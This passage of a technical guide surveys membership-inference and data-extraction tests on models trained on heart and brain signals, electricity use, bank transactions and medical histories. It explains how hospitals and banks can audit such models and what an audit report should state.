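Weak evidence from many windows can add up to strong evidence. If each of 100 windows has a ratio of only 1.1, the product is about 13,800. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the windows are independent, and overlapping windows share most of their data. If the 100 windows contain only as much information as five independent ones, the combined ratio should be 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. The product is therefore not a reliable measure of the odds that a person is a member. It is still useful for ranking people, as long as the tester sets the threshold using people known not to be in the training data.

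Ignoring correlation can also make a test weaker. In language models, the errors on neighbouring words are related. When Rossi and colleagues modelled those relationships instead of using one overall error per text, their test identified up to 87.5 times as many training texts at a 0.01% false-positive rate. Nobody knows whether the gain would be similar for heart signals or payments. Still, if a test that treats every point as independent identifies few training records, that is weak evidence of safety.

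### Trend and seasonality

A forecast's average error does not describe its shape. Two forecasts can have the same average error even if one is slightly too high throughout and the other has a peak in the wrong place. Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*, expected models to reproduce the shape of their training series especially well, so they added two signals that describe shape. For the trend, they fitted a smooth polynomial curve to the true continuation of the series and another to the forecast, then compared the coefficients. For seasonality, or repeating patterns, they used a Fourier transform to split both into waves of different frequencies, then compared the strengths of those waves.

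The researchers used ECGs from 600 people and brain recordings from 32, and trained six kinds of forecasting model on 42.5% of the people in each dataset. They did not train reference models. They assumed instead that the tester already knew some members and non-members, which is true of a hospital checking its own model, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. These are some of the true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate, for forecasts of five samples:

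| Data and model | Squared error only | Trend | Seasonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, PatchTST (3 million parameters) | 34% | 52% | 99% |
| ECG, TimesNet (160,000) | 3% | 14% | 36% |
| ECG, LSTM (34,000) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Brain, PatchTST | 7% | 28% | 63% |
| Brain, LSTM | 18% | 44% | 39% |
| Brain, DLinear (800) | 3% | 6% | 7% |

A hospital that tested the ECG version of TimesNet using only squared error would have found 3% of the members and probably called the model safe. Adding more signals does not always improve the test, though. On the ECG version of PatchTST, using trend and seasonality together found only 51% of the members.

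The design may be flawed because the classifiers also received the trend and seasonality of the true series, which do not depend on the model. With only about 14 people in the brain-signal training data, a classifier could have learned to recognise those people instead of detecting what the model had memorised. This probably explains little of the result. If recognising people were enough, the test should have worked on every model, but classifiers given the same signals identified only 2% of members for the LSTM trained on ECG data and 7% for the DLinear model trained on brain signals.

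### Brain signals and electricity

Koren and colleagues tested single records and left person-level tests for later work. Johansson and colleagues ran such tests on two datasets. One has a minute of brain signals from each of 100 hospital patients, recorded through three electrodes at 250 samples per second. The other has 15,000 hourly electricity readings from each of 100 customers in Portugal. Johansson and colleagues call these customers households, but most were probably businesses, because the researchers kept only customers whose average use was at least about 50 kilowatts, far more than a home needs.

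The models took 100 samples as input and predicted the next 20. A new window started at every sample, so each person supplied 14,881 windows. In each run, 20 people supplied the training data, 20 supplied data used in deciding when to stop training, and 20 served as non-members. The other 40 supplied data for the offline tests. For the full test, the researchers trained 64 reference models, each on a random half of the 40 members and non-members. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different people.

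The researchers attacked LSTM, an older architecture that reads a series one step at a time, and N-HiTS, a newer one that combines forecasts made at several time scales. N-HiTS forecast more accurately on both datasets. The first two columns of results below come from the same likelihood-ratio test, which used embeddings to compare forecasts with the actual values. The last two columns give the best result from any test the researchers tried.

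| Model attacked | Records found at 0.1% false positives | People found at zero false positives | People found, best test | People found, best offline test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signals, N-HiTS | 7.41% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Brain signals, LSTM | 3.57% | 31% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 2.16% | 48% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 3.50% | 33% | 38% | 9% |

An assessor who looked only at records in the top row would report that the test misses more than 92% of them. Yet in all five runs, every person in the training data scored higher than every person outside it. The record-level figure also depends on the test. On the same model, a classifier trained directly on forecasts and true values found 23.3% of records, three times as many, but slightly fewer people (96%).

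The trend and seasonality signals worked well in the likelihood-ratio test, where seasonality alone identified 7.28% of the brain-signal records on N-HiTS. The classifier method that Koren and colleagues used identified almost no records at this stricter false-positive rate and never more than 15% of people.

The researchers suggest three reasons why brain signals leaked more than electricity use: brain signals differ more between people, the model received three channels instead of one, and the samples were four milliseconds apart instead of an hour.

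The offline tests did much worse. With the embedding-based test, the share of people found on the brain-signal N-HiTS model fell from 100% to 8%. Another offline test reached 42%, but with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs. The researchers think the 40 people who supplied data for the offline tests may have been too different from the people under test. The full test is the right one for a hospital's internal audit, since the hospital has everyone's data. The offline results are closer to what an outsider could achieve with one target's recording and a public dataset of strangers.

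As the researchers lengthened the electricity forecasts from 5 to 80 hours, their tests generally found more of the records used in training. At person level, the classifier kept improving, but the likelihood-ratio tests peaked at around 20 hours. As the number of people in the training data rose from 10 to 20 and then 40, the tests found a smaller share of both records and people.

The tests also worked on brain signals when the tester had only a small fraction of a person's windows. If the researchers picked windows at random, even 5% of them would cover almost the whole minute, because each sample falls in up to 120 windows. The result does not mean that three seconds of someone's recording would be enough. The researchers also did not test an outsider who has a different recording of the same person, as a maker of heart monitors might.

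### What a cohort of 20 can show

If the scores were unrelated to membership, all 20 members would outrank all 20 non-members about once in 138 billion tries. This perfect result occurred five times, so the model clearly leaked information about whose data trained it.

The false-positive rate is much less certain. A test that wrongly flags 14% of all non-members would still flag none in a group of 20 about one time in twenty. Counting the five runs as 100 separate non-members lowers the 14% to 3%, but some people may have appeared in more than one run. The record-level rate is also less certain than it looks, because the nearly 300,000 windows come from only 20 non-members. A rate of 0.1% means about 300 false alarms, which could all come from one person with an unusual brain signal.

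Small pools can also inflate the result. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out that testers usually train all their reference models on overlapping parts of one fixed dataset. The models then resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would, so the bell curves are too narrow and too easy to tell apart. If each model uses a share *r* of the pool, the variance is multiplied by roughly 1 − *r*. When each model uses half the pool, as in Johansson and colleagues' full test, a true AUC of 0.70 would appear as about 0.77. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the effect on census records and images, and recommend at least correcting the variance by this factor. They did not test time series, but a pool of 40 people seems more likely to have this problem than one of thousands.

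Leakage also depends on the training set-up. Each moment of the brain recordings fell in up to 120 windows, and the model went through all of them as many as 50 times, so it was trained on each moment up to 6,000 times, compared with about once for the rain gauges. The hospital's encoder would use a new window every five seconds, so each moment of a long recording would appear only twice per pass. Its data also come from 80,000 patients. Both differences should reduce leakage, though they don't show by how much. The study shows that a forecasting model can reveal every person whose data trained it even when its record-level results look mild, but its percentages don't apply to a model trained on thousands of people.

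### How often a flag is right

If π is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flags that are correct is:

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take the 7.41% and 0.1% from the brain-signal test and suppose that an outsider checks 100,000 records, 1% of them members. The test flags 74 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so a flagged record is a member about 43% of the time.

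| Share of candidates who are members | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 7% |

A 43% chance would not prove membership in court, but it is a large jump from 1%, and an insurer or employer might act on it. The person-level test's reliability also depends heavily on its false-positive rate. If 1% of candidates are members and the test finds all of them, but its true false-positive rate is 3%, which is consistent with the data, only about a quarter of the people it flags would be members.

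Jebreel and Sánchez argue that most studies make the likelihood-ratio test look too reliable. Many assume that half the candidates are members, and many choose the threshold using the target model's scores for known members and non-members, information an outsider doesn't have. They set thresholds from reference models instead. On an image classifier trained with standard measures against overfitting, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. When 1% of candidates were members, about 67% of the flagged images were members. At such low false-positive rates, the flagged images also changed a good deal when they repeated the training, so a hospital shouldn't treat the patients flagged in one run as the only ones at risk.

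They also found that better training removed much of the leak. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the measures against overfitting cut the share of members found from 10.3% to 2.7%, and starting from a pretrained model cut it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Differential privacy also reduces leakage, but it usually lowers accuracy. However, the researchers tested one record at a time. A leak that is barely detectable in each window may be obvious once a tester combines thousands of windows from one person.

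### Tests on financial transactions

Johansson and colleagues list financial transactions among the data that nobody had yet tested in this way. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published test, a competition that Canada's Vector Institute ran between December 2024 and February 2025. The competition used about a million real transactions from about 5,300 clients of a Czech bank. The organisers trained models to generate artificial transactions, using 20,000 real ones for each model, and asked contestants to work out which real transactions each model had trained on.

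*Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team found 25% of the members at a 10% false-positive rate when it had only the artificial data, and 46% when it also had the model's parameters. These generators learn by removing random noise from real records, and they remove it slightly better from records they trained on. The error depends heavily on which noise the tester adds, so the team measured it for 300 samples of noise at seven settings each. A small neural network, trained on errors from other models whose training data the organisers had revealed, then combined the 2,100 errors into one score. With the parameters available, this raised the AUC from 0.67 for a single error to 0.79. A leading attack designed for image generators did little better than guessing.

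Models trained on bank transactions can reveal which transactions they were trained on, but 10% is a high false-positive rate. If 1% of candidates were members of the training data, only about 4% of those the winning team flagged would be members, even though the team had the model's parameters. The competition also treated each transaction as a separate row. If the organisers chose the 20,000 rows at random, a typical client had about four rows in the training data and many more outside it, so the results don't show whether an outsider could tell customers from non-customers.

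Other evidence is more limited. Jebreel and Sánchez included a standard dataset of 197,324 purchase records, again with no time order. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio test identified 4.5% of members, and 0.8% after measures against overfitting were applied. *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that a membership test on a fraud-detection model did no better than guessing. That test applied the same rule to every record, regardless of how hard each was to predict. Such tests can miss leaks that a likelihood-ratio test detects.

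There appears to be no published person-level test of a model trained on customers' payment histories, so the bank would have to run its own. It should choose a few thousand customers at random before training and leave them out of the training data. Customers who joined later are a poor substitute, because spending changes over time. Yang and colleagues had this problem with rainfall records, where a simple statistic could partly separate newer records from older ones without any model. The model's error also differed between the two periods by about twice the difference they wanted to measure between members and non-members.

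With 3,000 customers left out, a 0.1% false-positive rate means three false alarms, about the fewest that can support an estimate. The hospital can do the same for its ordinary ECGs, but its clinic for inherited heart disease has too few patients. Leaving out 50 of the 150 would waste a third of the data, and the hospital still couldn't measure a false-positive rate below 2%.

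## Measuring the risk to each person and through each kind of output

Suppose a model is trained on ECGs from 10,000 patients, and a membership test identifies ten of them with certainty but does no better than guessing on the other 9,990. The test's AUC is 1.0 for each of the ten and 0.5 for each of the others, so the average is 0.5005. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test flags 1.1% of members, compared with 1% for guessing. At a stricter 0.01%, it flags 0.11%, which is eleven times better than guessing, but many readers would still take such a small number as a sign of safety.

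In practice, a model can expose some records far more than the average record. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues that tested whether records could be identified as training data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the test identified the most exposed records 99.9% of the time and the average record 4% of the time.

### One record, many models

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) looked for such patients in seven clinical datasets. Five contain images (two sets of chest X-rays, plus mammograms, eye scans and skin photographs). The sixth is a table of 418,007 emergency-department visits. The seventh, PTB-XL, contains 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients.

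For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models to make a diagnosis or a similar prediction, using a random half of the patients for each model. Each patient's data was therefore used to train about 100 of the models, so the researchers could measure how reliably the likelihood-ratio test distinguished those models from the rest. They took steps to prevent overfitting, and the models performed almost as well as published ones.

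When the researchers pooled all the records in a dataset, the test did little better than guessing, but in every dataset it was nearly perfect for a small group of patients. Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that privacy has little meaning if it only works on average.

The researchers calculated the AUC for each record from the models' confidence in the correct answer. They converted each confidence *p* to ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values closer to a bell curve, and then used this formula:

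AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

As in the likelihood-ratio test, μ and σ are means and standard deviations, labelled 1 for models that trained on the record and 0 for models that did not. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the scores for one ECG average 2.0 with the ECG in training and 1.2 without it, which correspond to confidences of about 88% and 77%. If both standard deviations are 0.4, the formula gives 0.8 / √(0.16 + 0.16) = 1.41, and the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. This means that a randomly chosen model trained on the ECG will give it a higher score than a randomly chosen model trained without it about 92% of the time. If the standard deviations were 0.8, the same gap would give an AUC of 0.76.

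With 100 models of each kind, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.04 for a record whose true AUC is 0.5. Even if no patient in PTB-XL were at any risk, chance would therefore push the highest estimated AUC among its 18,869 patients to around 0.66, but not close to 1.0.

The hospital's clinic for inherited heart disease has too few patients to leave many out of training, and this design also solves that problem. The hospital can use each patient's data to train about half of the test models and leave it out of the rest, and can still train the final model on data from all 150 patients.

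The formula can miss a leak that happens only in rare training runs. The true-positive rate for each record at a low false-positive rate is a more direct measure, but it requires training far more models. Jälkö and colleagues trained 4,096 to calculate it at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The formula's other weakness is that it can overstate the risk, because all 200 models draw on the same pool of patients. Jälkö and colleagues' variance correction reduces the AUC of 0.92 in the example to 0.84. It would reduce an AUC of 0.95 to 0.88, and one of 0.99 to 0.95. The correction can be too large, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which the size of the pool doesn't affect. On census records, it underestimated the risk. Knolle and colleagues probably overstate how many patients face a near-perfect attack, but the most exposed patients would still be at risk even by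 the corrected estimate.

If assessors also want an average risk, pooling everyone's scores under one threshold can distort it, because that threshold may produce false alarms 5% of the time for one patient and almost never for another. Jälkö and colleagues found that this pooling overstated the average risk in all their experiments. To correct this, they subtract from each score the average for that record when it is not in training, then divide by the standard deviation, so that a threshold means the same thing for every record.

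### Patients with several records

A patient may have many records, each with its own AUC. Knolle and colleagues assign the patient the highest of these, because an outsider who can show that one record was in the training data has also shown that the patient's data was used.

They also kept all of a patient's records together when they divided the data. In early experiments they had assigned each record separately, and so underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records. If half of someone's X-rays are in the training data, the model also does better on the other half, which shrinks the difference the test relies on.

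Taking the highest AUC works well for PTB-XL, which has an average of 1.2 ECGs per patient, but not for a day-long recording cut into 17,279 windows. Each window's AUC contains some random error, so the highest of thousands would look worrying even for a patient at no risk.

The highest AUC can also understate a patient's risk, because an outsider can combine evidence from several records. If a patient has ten independent records with an AUC of 0.70 each, an outsider who holds all ten can combine them into a test with an AUC of about 0.95. For its long recordings, the hospital should therefore combine each patient's windows into one score per model and apply the formula once per patient.

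### Finding exposed records with less computation

Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole study would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. They kept the time low by using small images and, for most tests, models with about 1.5 million parameters. Training a large foundation model 200 times could cost more than a hospital can afford.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, propose a way to screen records using only the finished model. They start with linear regression, where they can calculate how much smaller the error on a record becomes, on average, when the record is in the training data:

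expected gap ≈ 2ε²h / (n − p)

Here ε is how far the record lies from the true relationship between inputs and answer, h measures how unusual its inputs are, n is the number of training records and p is the number of input variables. An ECG with an unusual shape leaks little if it fits that relationship, and so does an ordinary ECG that the model predicts with a small error. A record with three times the ε and twice the h of another has a gap 18 times as large. The gap shrinks as the number of training records grows.

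Most neural networks end in a linear layer, so the researchers apply a similar calculation to that layer. The resulting score identified the most exposed records better than the simpler method of using the model's error alone. A hospital could use the score to decide which patients' records need the full test.

Records found to be at risk should not simply be deleted. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that deletion often exposes other records, because once the most unusual ECGs are gone, the next most unusual stand out. This is known as the privacy onion effect.

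### What the outsider must already have

Kaissis, a senior researcher on the Knolle study, says in TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) that an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the target's data, and computers running models trained on similar data. The copy is often the hardest of these to get, so Knolle and colleagues also tested attackers who have only part of a record.

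For ECGs, they replaced eleven of the twelve leads with zeros and kept only lead I, which is roughly what a smartwatch records. In another test, they kept only short stretches of the signal. For emergency visits, they kept 20 of the 64 facts in each record: age, sex, vital signs, pain level, urgency and ten common complaints such as chest pain or dizziness. The attacks generally became weaker, but some patients still had high AUCs with only lead I or only the 20 facts.

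These tests give the attacker a little more information than many real attackers would have. The single lead came from the same ten seconds that the model had trained on, whereas a maker of heart monitors would have a recording from another day. A colleague may know that someone went to hospital with chest pain, but few people other than the staff who treated them would know their exact blood pressure on arrival. The results are more relevant to an attacker who has a stolen discharge letter or an ECG that the patient once sent to an insurer.

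### Who is most exposed

Knolle and colleagues then compared the 1% of records with the highest AUCs to the whole dataset. In the emergency data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were overrepresented by 126%, Black patients by 31% and patients with cancer by 18%. A record therefore had about a 2.3% chance of being in the top 1% if the patient had Medicaid, 1.3% if the patient was Black and 1.2% if the patient had cancer.

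Some differences in the images were much larger. Mammograms with findings that might be cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, even though the models had learned only to grade breast density.

The overrepresented groups were mostly small, with less than a fifth of a dataset's records. A model is trained on few examples of such patients, so each one has more influence on what it learns. But group size was only weakly to moderately related to risk, so it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also compared one characteristic at a time, so their results don't show whether insurance, for example, would still matter among patients of the same age with the same illness.

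The emergency data are a table with one row per visit, so these percentages may not apply to heart signals or payments. The hospital and the bank should make the same comparison on their own data. Customers with unusual incomes or spending would be an obvious group for the bank to check.

### Larger models

Risk also grew with model size. On the skin photographs, the researchers counted how many patients had an AUC of 0.95 or more:

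| Model | Image size (pixels) | Share of patients at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | none |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The largest jump came from giving the same transformer more detailed images, so parameter count is not the only cause. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers had to treat each photograph as coming from a different person.

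Models may have to memorise some rare cases to be more accurate, and on the skin photographs the larger models made better diagnoses. On one set of chest X-rays, the transformers also leaked more but were less accurate than the convolutional networks.

This study's evidence on model size comes entirely from images. Tests by Koren and colleagues suggest the same pattern for heart signals, since the largest forecasting model in their ECG results leaked the most, but those models also differed in design. A hospital choosing between a small and a large encoder should test both.

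### Scores and embeddings

The models in the Knolle study return a diagnosis and a confidence. An encoder can return other kinds of output, and Wang and colleagues compared how much each reveals about the people whose ECGs were used to train the encoder. They trained encoders separately on five public datasets and tested two kinds.

Contrastive encoders are trained on two slightly altered versions of each window, and training moves the embeddings of those two versions closer together and the embeddings of different windows further apart. Training a masked encoder involves hiding half of each window, and a second network, the decoder, is trained to restore that half from the encoder's output.

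The researchers tested three kinds of access:

- With a single score per window, the attacker sees how similar the embeddings of two altered versions are, or how well the masked model restores the hidden parts. The attacker queries up to 2,000 windows from a person and averages the 50 highest scores.
- With a learned combination, the attacker summarises a person's scores by their mean, spread, maximum and 90th percentile. A small neural network, trained on people whose membership the attacker already knows, turns these four numbers into one.
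- With embeddings, the attacker averages a person's embeddings and measures the distance to the five nearest known members. A short distance counts as evidence of membership.

These are the AUCs for one encoder of each kind:

| Training data | Contrastive: single score | Contrastive: learned | Contrastive: embeddings | Masked: single score | Masked: learned | Masked: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
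| Wearable recordings | 0.912 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| Heart failure | 0.580 | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Long-term recordings | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.750 | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.520 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.639 | 0.585 | 0.680 | 0.563 | 0.592 | 0.550 |
| High blood pressure | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.690 | 0.490 | 0.667 | 0.580 |

A membership test using the contrastive encoder's embeddings separated members from non-members perfectly in two small cohorts. In the largest cohort, people with high blood pressure, the test had an AUC of 0.690 and identified 26% of members at an intended false-positive rate of 1%.

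Wang and colleagues conclude that small cohorts leak most, but size can't be the only reason. Judging by the number of windows and the length of the recordings, the wearable dataset has at most about 20 recordings, the heart-failure dataset about 15 and the long-term dataset about seven. Yet the long-term dataset, the smallest of the three, had an AUC of 0.750, not 1.000.

The masked encoder often leaked more through its single score than through its embeddings. On the wearable recordings, the AUC was 0.944 for the score and 0.750 for the embeddings. A service that returns one number per window is therefore not necessarily safer than one that returns embeddings. If the hospital uses a masked encoder, it can share the encoder and keep the decoder, which partners would need to calculate the restoration error. It can't withhold a contrastive encoder's score in this way, because anyone who receives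 embeddings can submit two altered versions of a window and calculate the similarity of their embeddings.

Learned combinations helped only in some cases. For the masked encoder, they raised the AUC from 0.490 to 0.667 in the largest cohort but lowered it from 0.944 to 0.722 on the wearable recordings, where the network had very few people to learn from.

Many of these numbers are unreliable because the cohorts are small. In the embedding tests on the wearable and heart-failure datasets, every true-positive rate is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the researchers tested only seven members of each. They used equal numbers of members and non-members, so the lowest non-zero false-positive rate they could measure was about 14%. The paper also reports the embedding test in full but elsewhere describes it as future work.

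Still, all seven members would outrank all seven non-members by luck only once in 3,432 tries. The two groups clearly differed in some way that affected the ranking, but membership may not have been the cause.

### Detecting the person or the dataset

Wang and colleagues used nearly everyone in each dataset for training, so they took their non-members from the other datasets. The members of the heart-failure cohort all came from the same study, while the non-members had other conditions and their signals came from other devices, which recorded 128 to 1,000 samples per second. The researchers converted every signal to 250 samples per second, but they acknowledge that this conversion can leave traces.

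This matters most for the embedding test, which measures how close a person's embedding is to those of known members. A heart-failure patient from the same study whose data never trained the encoder would probably also have an embedding close to theirs. The AUC of 1.000 may therefore show only that the encoder can tell one dataset's recordings from another's, which a good encoder should be able to do.

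The researchers reply that linking someone to a particular hospital or study is itself a privacy risk. That is true if the outsider doesn't know where a recording came from. But if the origin can be inferred from the recording, an encoder trained on other people's data might reveal it just as well, and removing the person from the training data would not protect them.

Other membership research has the same problem. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight text and image datasets used to evaluate membership tests. They built "blind" tests that never query the model and look only for differences between the members and non-members. These beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets. In one dataset, the members were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members were pages from after the start of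 2023. A word-counting classifier identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best attack on a model.

Matching the groups afterwards may not be enough. Another of the eight datasets used image captions chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but the blind test still used unusual captions to identify 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) goes further and argues that nobody can know a test's false-positive rate without non-members from the right population.

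Knolle and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by dividing each dataset at random, but it remained in a smaller demonstration on two published chest X-ray models. They attacked these models using one downloaded reference model and no graphics processor, and obtained AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another. The researchers say that a real attacker would face such a difference too, but the attack may still have partly detected which hospital an X-ray came from rather than whether it was in the training data.

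The hospital can check its own test in two ways. It can train a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using only the recordings, with features such as noise level, heart rate and signal range. *FiMMIA* (2025) describes a similar check, in which the AUC should be around 0.5 if the groups match. The hospital can also run the full membership test on an encoder trained without data from any of these people. If the AUC is still well above 0.5, the test is detecting something other than membership.

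### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give enough detail for a reader to judge whether the test resembles the planned release. It should state:

- which outputs the tester could see, how many queries the tester made per person, and whether the partners will have the same access;
- what the tester already had, such as the exact training recording, one lead of it or a recording from another day, and whether the tester knew any other members;
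- how the tester chose the non-members, and the AUC of a classifier that ignores the model;
- how many people and models the test included, and the lowest false-positive rate that these numbers can measure;
- how the tester combined each person's windows, and whether all of a person's data stayed together when the tester divided it;
- how many people had an AUC above levels such as 0.8 and 0.95, before and after correcting for the shared pool, as well as the average;
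- which groups of people were overrepresented among the most exposed;
- how the tested models differed from the one for release in size, training data and settings.

The report should also give the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to European guidance on whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out, and to guidance from the UK regulator.

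Whether a model passes a privacy test can depend on what information the tester already had. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that a model should fail if the information that reveals a person's membership in the training data also identifies that person, as a unique diagnosis might. Under that rule, a model that reveals membership only from facts many patients share could pass.

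The published version should give counts of exposed patients and not a list of them, since an attacker could use the list to choose targets. The hospital should keep the list under the same protection as the ECGs and merge very small groups before it publishes any breakdown. If only two of the 150 clinic patients share a characteristic, a line in a table could identify them.

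## Testing whether the content of training data can be recovered

An outsider who runs a membership test must already hold at least part of the target's data. A leak is usually worse if it gives the outsider data they did not have. A model that generates sequences might reproduce part of a training record. For example, if the outsider enters fifty of a customer's payments, the model might output the next fifty. A model might also reveal one sensitive fact about someone in the training data, such as an HIV diagnosis, without reproducing the record. In federated learning, the central server might rebuild a patient's ECG from the updates that a hospital sends, before there is a finished model to test.

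Health and spending are partly predictable, so a finished model can correctly predict a person's records without having memorised them. A customer who has paid rent on the 1st of every month for two years will probably do so next month, and a model that never trained on that customer can forecast it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a tester must therefore try the same method on comparable sequences from outside the training data. They gave a language model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens (words or parts of words). It succeeded about 24% as often on passages outside its training data as on passages in it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false alarms.

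Their test compares a record's score with the scores of *N* records that were not in training. If *m* of those score at least as high, then:

p = (1 + m) / (N + 1)

A customer's record that scores higher than the records of 999 customers left out of training has a p-value of 0.001. With only 99 such customers, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A high p-value doesn't show that a record is safe, because a different prompt might still extract it.

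### Six tests on a model of medical histories

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, by Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, describes six tests for models trained on medical event histories. The researchers applied the tests to EHRMamba2 because its training data, the MIMIC-IV hospital records, are available to researchers. Each history is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, with markers for the time between them. The model can turn a history into an embedding or continue the history. The researchers gave the model no prompt, the patient's age (the only demographic fact it uses), or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes.

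One test measures how close the model's continuation comes to what really happened to the patient. Counting identical codes would be too strict, since two antibiotics may treat the same infection, so the researchers used a time-weighted distance:

d(s, s′) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · c(sᵢ, s′ⱼ)

Here c is the difference in meaning between code *i* in one sequence and code *j* in the other, according to a separate medical model. T is a weight that penalises each hour between the two codes, and the minimum means that the method matches the codes in the cheapest way. A continuation with a similar antibiotic is therefore close to the real history, one with an unrelated drug is further away, and the right drug at the wrong time also adds to the distance. (The paper uses T for both the matching and the time penalty, so anyone reusing the measure should check the published code.)

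For 3,000 patients in the training data, longer prompts produced continuations closer to the patients' actual records. But the closest matches were short histories made up mostly of routine blood tests with normal results, which would tell an outsider very little. The researchers didn't report the same measurement for patients outside the training data. Fifty codes from anyone's history make the next hundred easier to predict, so the improvement with longer prompts doesn't show memorisation.

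The sensitive-diagnosis test looks for more harmful disclosures. The researchers removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition from the prompt, generated many continuations and counted how many contained the condition. They flagged a patient if it appeared in more than 30%. These are the results for infectious diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis, which about 4.7% of patients had:

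| What the outsider knows | AUC | Patients with the disease who were flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | none | no flags |
| 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.4% | 35% |
| 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 50 codes | 0.742 | 1.8% | 41% |

The AUC here measures how well the scores rank patients with the disease above those without it. With 50 codes the ranking was fairly good, but few scores passed 30%, so recall (the share of affected patients who were flagged) was 1.8%. The reported figures imply 56 flags, 23 of them correct, and about 1,300 patients with a disease. An outsider would miss almost everyone with a disease, but a flagged patient would be nearly nine times as likely as the average patient to have one. Recall was higher for substance abuse (8.4%) and mental illness (11.4%).

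A correct flag may reflect ordinary medical inference rather than memorisation. One flagged patient's prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of continuations. The researchers regard this as reasonable because low counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and was soon discharged. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The researchers saw nothing in the prompt to justify this prediction and marked it as a failure that needed further testing. However, the result is weak evidence of memorisation, because heavy drinking is a common cause of falls and 31% is barely over the threshold.

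### What the other tests concluded

The follow-up test changes a personal detail in the prompt and checks whether the prediction changes. A model that predicts alcohol abuse only for a patient aged exactly 48 has probably memorised someone's data, but if it makes the same prediction at 46 and 50, it is probably using a general pattern. The researchers show one case of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, but don't say whether the alcohol abuse case is the patient with the falls. Predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, and those for alcohol abuse declined among older people, so the researchers attribute the predictions in both cases to general trends.

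To check that this test could detect memorisation, the researchers also built a toy model that always produced a rare digit, 9, after a sequence beginning with 0 and 1. When they changed the first digit, the share of outputs containing a 9 fell from 100% to about 2.4%. This shows that the test works when the memorised response depends on the detail that the tester changes. But a model that had linked a patient's diagnosis to an unusual series of blood results might keep predicting that diagnosis whatever age the tester entered, and the test would then miss the memorisation.

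The embedding probe is a small classifier that tries to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings. Its AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.57, which the researchers count as a pass. But the same model's continuations predicted infectious diseases with an AUC of 0.742 from 50 codes, so the model evidently had information that the probe failed to extract. Many of the probe's AUCs were exactly 0.500, which is what a classifier gets if it gives every patient the same score. A hospital should try a stronger probe before it concludes that its embeddings are safe.

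A membership test based on the codes to which the model assigned the lowest probability showed no significant difference between 10,000 training and test patients. It used no reference models, which limits how much it could detect. When the researchers tested small groups separately, the sensitive-diagnosis test flagged nobody over 85. Among patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data, two prompts gave worrying results, but those prompts already disclosed substance abuse and mental illness through codes for sedative dependence and a manic episode.

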